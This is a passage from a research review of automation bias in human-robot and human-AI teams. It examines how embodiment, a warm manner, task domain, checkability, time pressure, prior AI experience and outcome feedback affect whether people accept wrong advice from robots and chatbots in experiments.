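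*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* makes a similar distinction between informational influence (treating someone's answer as evidence) and normative influence (going along to fit in). According to its summary of earlier research, computers and robots readily exert informational influence, especially on difficult or rushed tasks. In experiments where people judged the lengths of lines, robots and avatars generally failed to exert normative influence unless they had strong humanlike cues, such as a human appearance or gaze. A humanlike appearance might therefore matter most when the right answer is obvious and only social pressure could make an employee abandon it, but Holbrook's task was too hard to test that.

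### Liking, stated trust and following

How much people like a robot, how much they say they trust it and how readily they accept its wrong advice can differ considerably. In *Seeing eye to eye*, Robb, Lopes and colleagues (2023) compared a Furhat robot head with a Google Home smart speaker. Thirty-one people, nearly all students, used both to direct a team of drones and wheeled robots during a simulated fire on an offshore platform. The two assistants had the same male voice, and a hidden experimenter chose their replies. The Furhat also looked at the participant or the display and changed its facial expression as events unfolded, so the comparison tested its appearance and behaviour together.

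Trust was practically identical on a 14-item questionnaire, at 83.6 out of 100 for the robot and 83.0 for the speaker. Satisfaction did not differ significantly either. When Robb and colleagues asked directly which assistant people would trust more in an emergency, 17 chose the robot, seven the speaker and seven neither. The researchers report this as significant because the three answers were not equally common. Among the 24 people who picked one of the two, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 7 would occur by chance about 6% of the time. People may have had a slight preference that the questionnaire missed, or they may have invented one when asked directly.

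Participants also decided faster which machine to send when the robot asked them than when the speaker did (a median of 4.4 seconds versus 5.0). Robb and colleagues see this as better performance in an emergency, but it could equally mean that people thought less before they answered. Because the assistants never gave wrong advice, the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In *Botson* (2026), participants spoke to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, through a low-cost robot and through voice alone. They rated the voice as more helpful (4.33 against 2.83), partly because it sounded more natural and the conversation flowed better. But when the researchers asked which one they trusted more to give correct or useful answers, the average response was exactly neutral.

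Making an agent more humanlike does not always make it more likeable. In *User Experience and Socioemotional Evaluation of Virtual Therapist Character Types*, a virtual-reality experiment, participants liked the realistic virtual human therapist least, and several called it "uncanny".

People can trust a robot less and still follow its instructions. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically. Participants found it less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were just as willing to carry out its instructions, including some that damaged property or disclosed private information.

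Few of these experiments used a robot that could converse freely, and Holbrook's and Haring's robots used scripted lines. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) noted that studies of robots driven by language models had mostly measured acceptance or how well people completed a task, and that none had recorded whether people changed their decisions to match a robot's suggestions. A robot that can answer objections might influence people more through its manner than the scripted robots did, but it could also expose its own mistakes when an employee questions it.

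### A warm manner without a body

Chatbots have no body, so researchers can use them to study the effect of manner alone. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that suggested the right answer to three of them and a wrong answer to the others. Some participants had a neutral chatbot. The rest had a warm one, which gave the same information but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

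Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer (p = .030). For someone with a 50% chance of agreeing otherwise, warmth would raise that chance to 67% (95% confidence interval about 52% to 80%).

Warmth raised the odds of agreeing with the chatbot's right answers (by a factor of 1.9, p = .057) almost as much as with its wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that only the effect on wrong answers was significant, but the results do not show that warmth works differently on errors. It more likely makes people readier to agree in general, without affecting how well they tell good answers from bad. If so, a company whose robot is usually right might gain more from a friendly manner than it loses, unless the rare errors are serious.

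The warm chatbot did not significantly reduce accuracy, even on the questions it got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so people who rejected the chatbot's answer could still choose another wrong one.

Warmth also did not significantly change how often people checked. That depended mostly on the person, as 82 participants visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. This counts against the idea that a friendly adviser makes people check less, at least when checking means opening another page. The result fits better with the idea that warmth nudges people when they have to choose between conflicting sources.

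The warmer chatbot combined emojis, praise and a friendly closing line, so any of them could have produced the effect. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.8 out of 7, against 5.7 for the warmer one), and a curt adviser might have had less influence than either. The result needs replication, but it agrees with the earlier finding that an incompetent robot misled people more often when it had been attentive to them. Of the three properties, manner has the best evidence, and a company can change it without buying a new robot.

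### The comparison that would settle it

Researchers could settle much of this by giving employees the same recommendations, including the same errors, from a robot in the room, a screen and a person. Each wrong recommendation should conflict with something employees can check, such as the date on a label, and the software should record whether they check it. Another group should work without advice, as a baseline.

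Such an experiment would have to be larger than most of those so far. Suppose employees accept 50% of wrong advice from the screen and 60% from the robot. If each person sees six errors and the answers from the same person correlate at 0.2, the researchers need about 130 people per adviser to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, each person has to work through 60 recommendations to see six errors.

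To find out which property is responsible, the researchers could add three conditions: the same robot on live video to test the effect of presence, a robot with the same voice but no human shape to test appearance, and a robot that gives only its recommendation to test manner.

Giving every machine the same script can limit how a robot uses its body. *Multimodal interactive assistance for inclusive collection of patient-reported outcome measures* describes a trial in which a robot, an avatar and a voice helped patients complete questionnaires. Embodiment made little difference, but the researchers note that the shared script may have kept the robot from using its body for anything relevant. They also caution that failing to detect an effect does not prove that there is none. In a warehouse, a robot could point to the pallet it means. Experimenters could fix each recommendation in advance,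 including the wrong ones, and have a language model choose the wording and answer questions on every machine.

A study comparing a robot with a screen would be hard to interpret without a human adviser as a third condition. If employees followed the robot and the screen equally, and both more than the person, the robot's body would matter little, and an employer should concentrate on what staff believe about the machine's accuracy. If they followed the robot and the person more than the screen, social pressure would be the likelier explanation, and letting staff overrule the robot out of its sight might help.

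## How the kind of task changes the bias

An employee might reject a robot's bad advice about an invoice but accept equally bad advice about a job applicant. The tasks differ in several ways, so an employer who noticed this would not know which differences mattered. At least four features of a task could affect the bias.

A task's domain is the kind of judgement it requires. Analytical tasks require measurement or calculation, emotional or social tasks require understanding people, and moral tasks require deciding what is right. Complexity is how much information an employee has to combine. Checkability is how easily she can find out whether a particular recommendation is wrong. Time pressure means she has too little time to do the task properly.

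A task's complexity is separate from how easily its result can be checked, though the two are easy to confuse because complex tasks are often hard to check. Drawing up a rota for 30 people is complex, but an employee can easily spot that a proposed rota puts someone in two places at once. Remembering whether a caller said "fifteen" or "fifty" is a simple task, but the employee can't check the answer if nobody recorded the call.

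A rough rule shows how the four features could affect over-reliance. An employee should check a recommendation when

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, d is the probability that a check would expose the mistake, L is the loss from acting on it, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a robot is wrong about 5% of invoices, a check catches 90% of its mistakes, and each mistake costs €400. Checking is then worth €18 per invoice. Five minutes of an employee's time at €30 an hour costs €2.50, so she should check. If a check caught only 10% of the mistakes, it would be worth €2, and she would do better to accept the advice.

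The task's domain mainly changes the employee's estimate of p, since she may expect a robot to be good with numbers and bad with people. A task that is hard to check has a low d or a high c. Time pressure raises c because she needs the time for something else. Complexity can make checking slower and less effective, and it also makes her less sure of her own answer. Employees don't make this calculation explicitly, but it distinguishes skipping the €18 check, which invites automation bias, from skipping the €2 check, which is sensible.

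### Sounds, weights and swimming caps

In the Darmstadt experiments, automation bias was stronger on emotional tasks than on analytical ones. An earlier experiment with a physical robot seems to show the opposite. *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance* (2015), by Gaudiello and colleagues, tested 56 adults aged 19 to 65 in a Paris laboratory. Participants sat in front of iCub, a humanoid robot about a metre tall and shaped like a four-year-old child. They believed the robot was acting on its own, but a hidden operator chose its answers.

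In the "functional" task, participants judged which of two sounds was higher, which of two objects was heavier and which colour dominated a picture. The experimenter then asked the robot the same question, after which participants could change their answer. The robot agreed with them on the three obvious questions and contradicted them on the other nine. In early trials, people had suspected a strategy when the robot also disputed obvious answers.

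In the "social" task, participants chose which of two objects was more important in a setting, for example a swimming cap or flip-flops at a pool. The robot contradicted all three of their answers.

On average, participants switched to the robot's answer in 31.5% of disagreements over functional questions and 19.9% of those over social questions (p < .001). Thirteen people switched at least half the time on functional questions, compared with three on social questions. Nearly half of the participants never switched on a social question.

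Participants' comments fit the ability view. Some said they would rather rely on the robot's perception than their own, although a musician trusted her own ear for the sounds. On the social questions, people objected that the robot had never been to a swimming pool or out in the rain. Some tried to persuade the robot, for example by explaining that public pools in Paris require a swimming cap.

Neither percentage measures over-reliance. The social questions had no right answer, so a participant who preferred the cap had no reason to give it up, but doing so was not an error. On the hard functional questions, the robot disagreed with participants whether or not they were right, and one pair of bottles weighed the same. Participants who switched may have given up a right answer, corrected a wrong one or exchanged one wrong answer for another.

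The tasks also differed in ways that had little to do with domain. On the functional task, the robot could gain some credibility by agreeing with the obvious answers, which it could not do on the social task. Its childlike body may also have hurt its credibility more on questions about everyday experience than on questions about weight.

Changing an answer was also an imperfect sign of belief. Some participants kept their answer to a functional question even when they thought the robot was right, because they wanted to report what they themselves had perceived. Another did not want to contradict the robot because it was cute. Gaudiello and colleagues therefore showed that people changed their answers less often on these social questions, but not that people are better at resisting a robot's social mistakes.

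### Choosing whom to ask

In *Good advice is beyond all price*, Hertz and Wiese (2019) let participants choose a human, a robot or a computer as their adviser for a social or an analytical task. Some participants knew which task they would do when they chose, while the others found out afterwards.

People tended to favour machines for analytical tasks and humans for social ones, and they preferred a human when they did not yet know the task. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on AI advisers, suggests that such preferences may arise because people consider humans more competent at judging emotions and AI more competent at technical or mathematical work.

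The review also treats asking for advice and using it as separate outcomes. Someone who would never choose a robot to advise her about a distressed colleague may still follow its advice if no other adviser is available. Many employees would be in that position, since the company usually chooses their adviser.

### Moral advice from an AI supervisor

The best evidence on moral advice comes from *Employees adhere less to advice on moral behavior from artificial intelligence supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2025). In six experiments, people imagined working for a company and received a recommendation from a human or an AI supervisor. The AI supervisor was only a written description, so the experiments involved no robot.

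In each experiment, participants stated how much money, time or exercise they would give to a good cause, read the supervisor's recommendation and answered again. The 2024 preprint, *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors are less likely to be followed*, reports the average weight of advice (1 means full adoption):

| Imagined request | Participants recruited | Human supervisor | AI supervisor |
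|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer for environmental work | 180 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Walk for a disability charity | 172 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Donate to a team member in difficulty | 250 | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Donate to disaster relief, with the donation counting towards one's evaluation | 272, including a group whose donation did not count | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Donate towards surgery for a colleague's child | 269 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
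| Volunteer at a children's home | 330, including a group with a humanlike AI | 0.72 | 0.42 |

All six differences were statistically significant, but the first only barely (p = .047), and it was no longer significant after Xu and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and familiarity with AI.

They attribute the gap to evaluation apprehension, the worry about how someone will judge you. In the disaster-relief experiment, the difference between the supervisors was no longer significant when participants learned that the donation would not count towards their evaluation. But in two other experiments that measured this worry, it accounted for only an estimated one tenth or so of the gap in one and about two fifths in the other. Other beliefs about AI probably contribute too.

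These results are not evidence that people resist automation bias in moral matters, because nothing in the scenarios showed that the supervisors' advice was wrong. The supervisors asked for generous acts, though some were demanding, such as the recommended 416 hours of volunteering a year, or eight hours a week. A participant who gave less than the AI recommended had not detected an error, and if the recommendation was good, her response was closer to under-reliance.

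*Employees adhere more to unethical instructions* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2024) comes closer to testing over-reliance, because it uses instructions that employees ought to refuse. In four experiments with 1,701 participants in total, including one experiment with real incentives, people followed unethical instructions less when they came from an AI supervisor than from a human one. Participants attributed less of a mind to the AI, which helped explain the difference.

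Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that people discount an AI's moral guidance whether it is good or bad, which would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. The scenarios differed too much for a firm conclusion, and an instruction from a boss puts pressure on people that a robot's recommendation may not.

Xu's experiments also did not compare moral advice with any other kind. They compared an AI with a person, and the gap might also have appeared on an analytical task, though there is some reason to doubt it. When Logg and colleagues asked people to guess a weight from a photograph, the "algorithm" label raised the weight of advice by 0.15, whereas in Xu's charity walk the AI supervisor lowered it by 0.19. The domain may explain the reversal, but so may the human alternative, which was anonymous strangers in Logg's study and a boss who would evaluate the participants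 in Xu's.

People advised by a robot in a field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, expressed similar doubts. Participants made ethical decisions in a military setting with advice from a robot or a human. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Those who agreed with the robot tended to give their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. None described following it blindly, but people who had done so might not have noticed or admitted it. Their written reasons show how they justified their decisions, but measuring over-reliance would require advice that was demonstrably wrong.

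### Whether the findings conflict

These studies measured different things. Hertz and Wiese recorded whom people chose to ask. Gaudiello counted how often people changed an answer after a robot disagreed, and Xu compared how far people moved towards a machine's recommendation and towards a human's. Only the Darmstadt experiments set out to measure automation bias on emotional and analytical tasks with a robot.

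People can accept less advice in one domain and still accept more of the wrong advice there. In this invented example, the robot is right 90% of the time in both domains:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical task | 95% | 30% | 88.5% |
| Emotional task | 60% | 50% | 59% |

Employees in this example distrust the robot on emotional matters and reject much of its good advice. They also have trouble recognising its mistakes, so over-reliance is 20 percentage points higher on the emotional task. Measuring only overall acceptance would suggest that people defer to robots more on analytical tasks, while measuring how often they accept planted errors would suggest that they defer more on emotional ones.

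The word "emotional" may also cover different activities, such as recognising that a colleague is angry, deciding how to comfort her, or making an unrelated decision while upset. Recognising anger can have a right answer, and a robot with a good camera might be better at it than a tired manager. Comforting somebody depends more on knowing them. Gaudiello's social questions, such as whether to choose a cap or flip-flops, involved common sense and local rules but hardly any emotion. It is not clear from the Darmstadt abstracts which sort of task they mean.

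Part of the Darmstadt difference might arise without any influence from the robot, if people make more mistakes of their own on emotional tasks. On yes-or-no questions, someone who ignores the robot but gets 40% of the emotional questions and 10% of the analytical ones wrong will appear to accept 40% of the robot's errors on emotional tasks and 10% on analytical ones.

The findings do not really contradict each other, but there is little support for a general rule about domain. The evidence that emotional tasks strengthen automation bias comes from a single research programme. There is better evidence that people prefer human guidance on social and moral matters, but it concerns whom they ask and how much they listen. An employer cannot infer from it that staff will catch a robot's mistakes about people.

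### Complex tasks and tasks that are hard to check

Some of the apparent effect of domain may come from how easily employees can check the advice. If bias is stronger on emotional tasks because the advice is harder to check, the difference should shrink when employees can check advice on emotional and other tasks equally well.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a paper about software, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have mostly linked automation bias to multitasking, but that it also occurs when people have a single task. Citing 2017 work by Lyell and colleagues, they suggest that the difficulty of verifying the system's output may itself contribute.

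The earlier experiments only partly fit the idea that easily checked evidence reduces the bias. Staff on the simulated labour ward, where some of the bad advice was plainly impossible, accepted much less of it than people who had to judge from a glimpse of a photograph or from ambiguous ship movements. But the students in Skitka's experiment followed most of the wrong directives even though they had accurate gauges in front of them. Such evidence helps only if people check it, and according to the attention model, other work can keep them from doing so.

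These results come from different people, advisers and tasks, so they cannot isolate the effect of how easy the advice is to check. A researcher could isolate it by giving employees the same recommendation about the same invoice, with the matching purchase order open beside it in one condition and three menus away in the other. The judgement would be equally complex in both conditions, and only the effort of checking would differ.

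There is even less evidence on how task complexity affects the bias when the adviser is a robot. In the Darmstadt work, complexity moderated the effect of the robot's competence, but this doesn't show whether complex tasks produce more bias overall.

Complexity can also change the type of bias. On a simple task, an employee who reads the evidence will usually see that the robot is wrong, so most errors should come from not reading the evidence, which is weak automation bias. On a complex task, she may show strong automation bias, where she reads everything, finds that the robot disagrees with her and assumes she has overlooked something.

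### Ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure in the pathology experiment cited earlier as an example of strong automation bias. They had the 28 experts assess 20 images alone, then again with the AI's estimates at least two weeks later. In each round, the experts assessed half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

The researchers counted automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold, but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 assisted assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it (7% each).

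Time pressure may still have had an effect, even though the counts were identical. With so few cases, the margin of error for the difference is about 4 percentage points either way, which is large compared with a rate of 7%.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure worsened the bias. In the 19 cases with a countdown, the final estimates were off by 27.8 percentage points on average, compared with 19.4 in the 19 cases without one. But the errors varied widely within each group. If the cases are independent, the margin of error for the 8-point difference is about 12 points, so chance could easily account for it.

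There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. The researchers measured reliance with a variant of the weight of advice:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = .017).

The formula counts any change in an estimate as reliance, even a change away from the advice. If an expert first estimates 30%, the AI estimates 50% and she then changes her estimate to 20%, her score is 10 / (30 + 10), or 0.25, whereas the ordinary weight of advice would be −0.5. Two weeks also passed between the experts' first and second estimates, so the two could differ simply because the experts were looking at the image afresh. Hurried estimates may vary more from one occasion to the next, which could change the score even if hurrying did not make experts rely more on the AI. A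 group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how much estimates change by themselves.

Relying more on the AI was not necessarily worse. The countdown increased the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without the AI, and from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. If an expert's own estimates get worse when she is rushed and the AI's do not, she has good reason to give the AI more weight, though doing so can hurt in cases where her first judgement was right.

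Earlier findings on time pressure are mixed. Among the studies that Rosbach and colleagues review, Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people depended more on automation when time was short, but Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they relied on it less. Two other studies examined anchoring, the tendency for later judgements to stay close to an initial number or suggestion. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that time limits strengthened anchoring on an AI's predictions of student performance, while Zong and Guo (2022) found no significant effect of time pressure on anchoring when consumers judged prices.

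Time pressure may make people drop whatever takes longest. If checking the evidence takes a minute and reading the advice takes a second, a hurried employee will rely on the advice and skip the check. If she can judge the case at a glance but the robot needs 20 seconds to speak, she may stop listening to it. Experimenters could test this by varying how long the robot takes to give its advice.

The kind of time pressure may also matter. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually rushed by the number of cases waiting, whereas their experiment put a countdown on each image. A pathologist with a long queue can spend five minutes on a suspicious case and hurry through the next ten cases, but a countdown on each image prevents this.

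### Three office tasks

No experiment has compared robotic advice on the three tasks below, so the predictions are inferences from the evidence above. They assume that the robot is usually right.

| | Checking an invoice | Judging a job applicant | Answering an upset customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Analytical | Social, partly moral | Emotional |
| Complexity | Usually low | High | Moderate |
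| Checkability | High | Low for overall suitability, high for some facts | Low before the reply, better afterwards |
| Time pressure | High at the end of the month | Often moderate | High |
| Predicted over-reliance | Low when staff check, higher when they are busy | High | High for the first reply, lower after that |

Suppose a robot tells an accounts clerk to pay an invoice that the company already paid last week. She can find the mistake in seconds by looking up the invoice number in the ledger. If she looks, she will probably trust the ledger over the robot, even if she thinks the robot is better at arithmetic. The main danger is therefore that she won't look (weak automation bias), especially at the end of the month when hundreds of invoices are waiting. Showing possible duplicates on the same screen should help more than a general warning that robots make mistakes.

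A robot's advice about a job applicant is much harder to test. A manager may learn after a year that someone she hired was a poor choice, but she will rarely learn that someone she rejected would have been excellent. If the robot calls an applicant unreliable and the manager had a good impression of her, that impression is the manager's only reason to doubt the advice. Hertz and Wiese's results suggest that she might have preferred to ask a colleague, but she could still follow the robot's advice.

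Managers can check some of the robot's advice about applicants. For example, the robot may report that an applicant lacks a required certificate when the certificate is in her file. A manager who follows this advice without opening the file shows automation bias in the strict sense. If the robot instead raises vague doubts about the applicant's character, the manager may have no evidence that could prove it wrong. A company could have the robot list its factual claims separately from its overall recommendation, so that managers know which parts to check.

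Managers might resist a robot's hiring advice more because hiring raises moral questions, but only if they can see the moral problem. If the results on unethical instructions carry over to hiring, an open instruction to reject older applicants would probably meet more resistance when it came from a robot than when it came from a human boss. But a ranking that quietly disadvantages the same applicants would not look like a moral matter.

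An employee dealing with an upset customer has only a few seconds to respond. If the customer asks for an apology and the robot suggests offering a discount, the employee has heard the evidence against the advice but may have no time to think about it, and could easily follow the robot in the first reply. If the customer then gets angrier, the employee learns at once that the advice was poor and should be less inclined to take the next suggestion.

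This last prediction is the least certain because the evidence on domain is mixed. A service desk employee who thinks a robot cannot understand an angry person may ignore its advice from the start, as many of Gaudiello's participants did on the social questions. But if she doubts her own ability to calm people down, she may follow the robot's advice, as the Darmstadt result suggests.

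## What prior experience does

The service-desk employee might doubt the robot because she has calmed hundreds of angry customers herself, because she knows how language models go wrong, or because the robot gave her bad advice last week. These kinds of experience could affect automation bias in different ways. Skill in the task helps her see that a recommendation is wrong. General knowledge of AI shapes what she expects of a machine she has never used. She learns how well this robot performs from working with it, provided that she finds out when it was wrong.

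An employee can have a lot of experience with the job and little with AI, or the reverse. A warehouse supervisor with twenty years in the job may never have used a chatbot, while a trainee who uses one every day may not know which date on a label matters.

### Knowing about AI in general

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia). The samples were representative, except that those in Russia and China covered only city dwellers. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft with partly or completely obscured features.

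In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then suggested an answer, and participants could change theirs. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1, based on how much they had heard about AI, whether they had programmed or used AI applications, and how they did on two quiz questions. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background to be averse to AI, people with a little to rely on it too much, and people with a lot to rely on it about as much as it deserved. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their competence. The results seem to fit this pattern. According to their statistical model, people with the least background changed their answer in 20% of rounds with an AI. As background increased, the rate rose to a peak of 25%, then fell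 to 16% for people with the most.

These percentages combine right and wrong suggestions, so they are not over-reliance rates. They also understate how often people deferred when the adviser disagreed with them. An adviser that is right half the time will disagree with half of anyone's answers, and people have little reason to switch when it agrees. Switching in 25% of all rounds therefore means switching after about 50% of disagreements.

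The evidence that switching falls at higher scores is weaker than the evidence that it rises at lower ones. The published coefficients put the peak at a score of 0.42, but three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so for most people a stronger background went with more switching. In the raw averages, though, the peak comes earlier, near the mean score of 0.22. The 16% figure applies only at a score of 1, which nobody reached; at the highest actual score, 0.86, the same coefficients give about 19%.

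That is almost the same as the 20% at the bottom of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn call the low rate aversion when people know little about AI and appropriate reliance when they know a lot, but the rate alone can't show which description is right. The share of switches that corrected a mistake is better evidence that knowledge of AI improves calibration. Among participants who did badly in practice and had little AI background, only about half of the switches corrected a mistake and the rest introduced one, which is what guessing and then switching blindly would produce. The share rose to nearly 70% as background increased, although few participants had that much.

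People can also use AI often without learning where it fails. Among the high-school students in *Sense and Sensibility*, those who used language models more than average followed the robot's wrong answers 71% more than the others did (p = .038). The researchers had predicted this result from an earlier study, which makes it more credible. But they compared the 40 students on about two dozen questionnaire items, and with that many comparisons, at least one would probably be significant by chance.

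### Skill and self-confidence

When an employee disagrees with a robot, she weighs her confidence in her own answer against her trust in the robot. This works well only if she is more confident when she is right than when she is wrong. Skilled employees who doubt themselves will give up correct answers, and overconfident employees with little skill will reject good advice.

In the aircraft task, people who got none of the practice rounds right changed their answer in just over 25% of rounds with an AI, compared with 18% for people who got all five right. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, but it also measures skill, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Few participants had much skill, as the average practice score was 2.65 out of five, barely better than guessing.

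People who did well in practice were also more influenced by how thoroughly the AI was said to have been tested. Horowitz and Kahn described the AI either as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. The best performers switched in about 20% of rounds with the tested AI and 16% with the one still being tested. The description made little difference to people who had done badly, perhaps because they felt that almost any help was better than their own guess.

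Low self-confidence can also keep people relying on a bad adviser. Chong and colleagues (2022), whom Horowitz and Kahn cite, found that people often blamed themselves for a poorly performing AI's mistakes and kept relying on it.

Skill seems to give less protection when the adviser gives reasons for its answers. Most of the students in *Sense and Sensibility* had taken a diagnostic test on electric circuits, the subject of the robot's questions, a month before they met the robot. Their ability had no detectable relation to how readily they gave in when they disagreed with it (p = .70). The robot gave four arguments for each answer, right or wrong, so even a student who knew some physics had to find the flaw in an explanation. With only 40 students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of ability.

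The labour-ward experiment cannot settle whether expertise helps, because it included no novices.

### After a robot has failed

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it work. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the experiment. A robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led 42 volunteers, mostly college students, to a conference room while a hidden researcher controlled it. With some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. With several others, it stopped and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

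The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered through. Robinette said all of them followed it, however badly it had performed earlier. They questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room with furniture in the way.

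The blocked room is much better evidence of automation bias than the back exit, because people could see that the room was a poor way out. Going to the back exit was not clearly a mistake, since it may have been safe and a volunteer could reasonably suppose that an emergency robot knew where the fire was.

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two online experiments that recruited 235 people. Participants had to get out of a virtual maze quickly, and decided before each of two rounds whether they wanted a robot to guide them. Some robots went straight to the exit, while others took a long detour or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. Self-reported trust was 53% lower after poor guidance, and most people who had lost trust chose to do without the robot in the second round.

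The emergency may explain the difference. The Georgia Tech researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of the alarm. Wagner (2021) argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that people in an evacuation are tense and confused and react to a robot without considering its performance, whereas people who use robots in calmer settings usually do. If so, the maze study is the better guide to most office work. Wagner adds that people in ordinary settings are sometimes tense too. An employee facing a furious customer may behave more like the volunteers in the evacuation.

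Other explanations are also possible. The maze robot failed at the same job that participants were about to give it again, whereas the robot in the building had failed to find a meeting room, which is weaker evidence of whether it knows the fire exits. The maze participants also decided in advance whether to use a robot at all, so their choice was closer to deciding whether to adopt a tool than to accepting a particular piece of advice.

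Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, used a simulated office evacuation to test whether a robot could win back lost trust by apologising or promising to do better. An employer should want that only if the robot has improved, since otherwise an apology or promise could restore over-reliance.

### Three weeks without a mistake

In the fire and maze experiments, the robot failed early, but a company's robot is more likely to fail after a long run of success. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) simulated this with 110 people, mainly students. Participants imagined being on a 28-day safari while a robot, shown on video, fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between an enjoyable jungle trip and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the feeding and call for help if necessary. The robot worked perfectly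 for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth, and the cat died if the participant chose the jungle on those days.

| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Checks per person | none | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

By the end, 58% of the cats had died. These were omission errors, because participants could have checked.

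Checking a little less each week was not foolish in itself, but three weeks without a failure are weaker evidence of reliability than people may think. A robot that fails on 13% of days still has a 5% chance of getting through 21 days without a failure. Three such weeks therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about once a week, which is far too high if a failure can kill a cat.

Participants probably differed a lot in how often they checked. If everyone had checked on a random third of days, in line with the average of 2.3 checks in week 3, between 30% and 45% of the cats would have died, depending on how late a check could still save them. More died than that, so some participants must have checked much less than the average. An employer who looks only at a team's average number of checks would miss these people.

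Ullrich and colleagues also varied what participants knew beforehand. Half saw a video of the robot preparing food successfully, and half saw it fail. Half read enthusiastic customer reviews, and half read disappointed ones. Initial trust was 6.5 after the successful demonstration and 3.5 after the failed one, but after a week of good performance the scores were closer, at 7.6 and 6.8. The reviews had a smaller initial effect, which disappeared within a week.

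Neither the video nor the reviews significantly changed how often people checked. Cats died for 52% of the participants who had seen the robot fail and 64% of those who had seen it succeed. The margin of error was about 18 percentage points, so seeing the robot fail could have helped a good deal or not at all.

Ullrich and colleagues conclude that people's own experience outweighed the demonstration and the reviews. It probably did, but every participant had the same experience with the robot, so there was no comparison group with a less reliable robot. Some of the fall in checking could also be due to boredom with the drive.

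### Finding out whether the adviser was right

Participants on the imaginary safari learned about a failure only if they checked. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones and colleagues (2026), directly tests the effect of learning the outcome. In one experiment, 420 undergraduates answered questions on science, logic and probability, then received advice on five of them. Some discussed each question by text with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, while others saw only a one-line recommendation. On the first four questions, the adviser was either always right or always wrong. About half the students learned the correct answer after each question.

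The fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so the share of students who adopted it is an over-reliance rate:

| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line recommendation, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
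| One-line recommendation, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, with only about 50 students in each group. With feedback, students were about three times as likely to follow the wrong advice when the adviser had been right before.

Feedback can therefore either weaken or strengthen automation bias. It protected students from an adviser that was always wrong, but students who had learned that the adviser was right four times out of four were more likely to abandon a correct answer on its advice than those who had received no feedback (67% against 38%). An employee who sees that her robot is nearly always right has good reason to follow it, so she is more likely to miss its rare mistakes.

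Students without feedback noticed some of the errors. When they initially disagreed with the chatbot on the first four questions, they switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But rejecting some of its wrong answers didn't make them warier on the fifth question. They sometimes recognized a bad argument without concluding that the chatbot was a bad adviser, presumably because nobody confirmed that they had been right to object.

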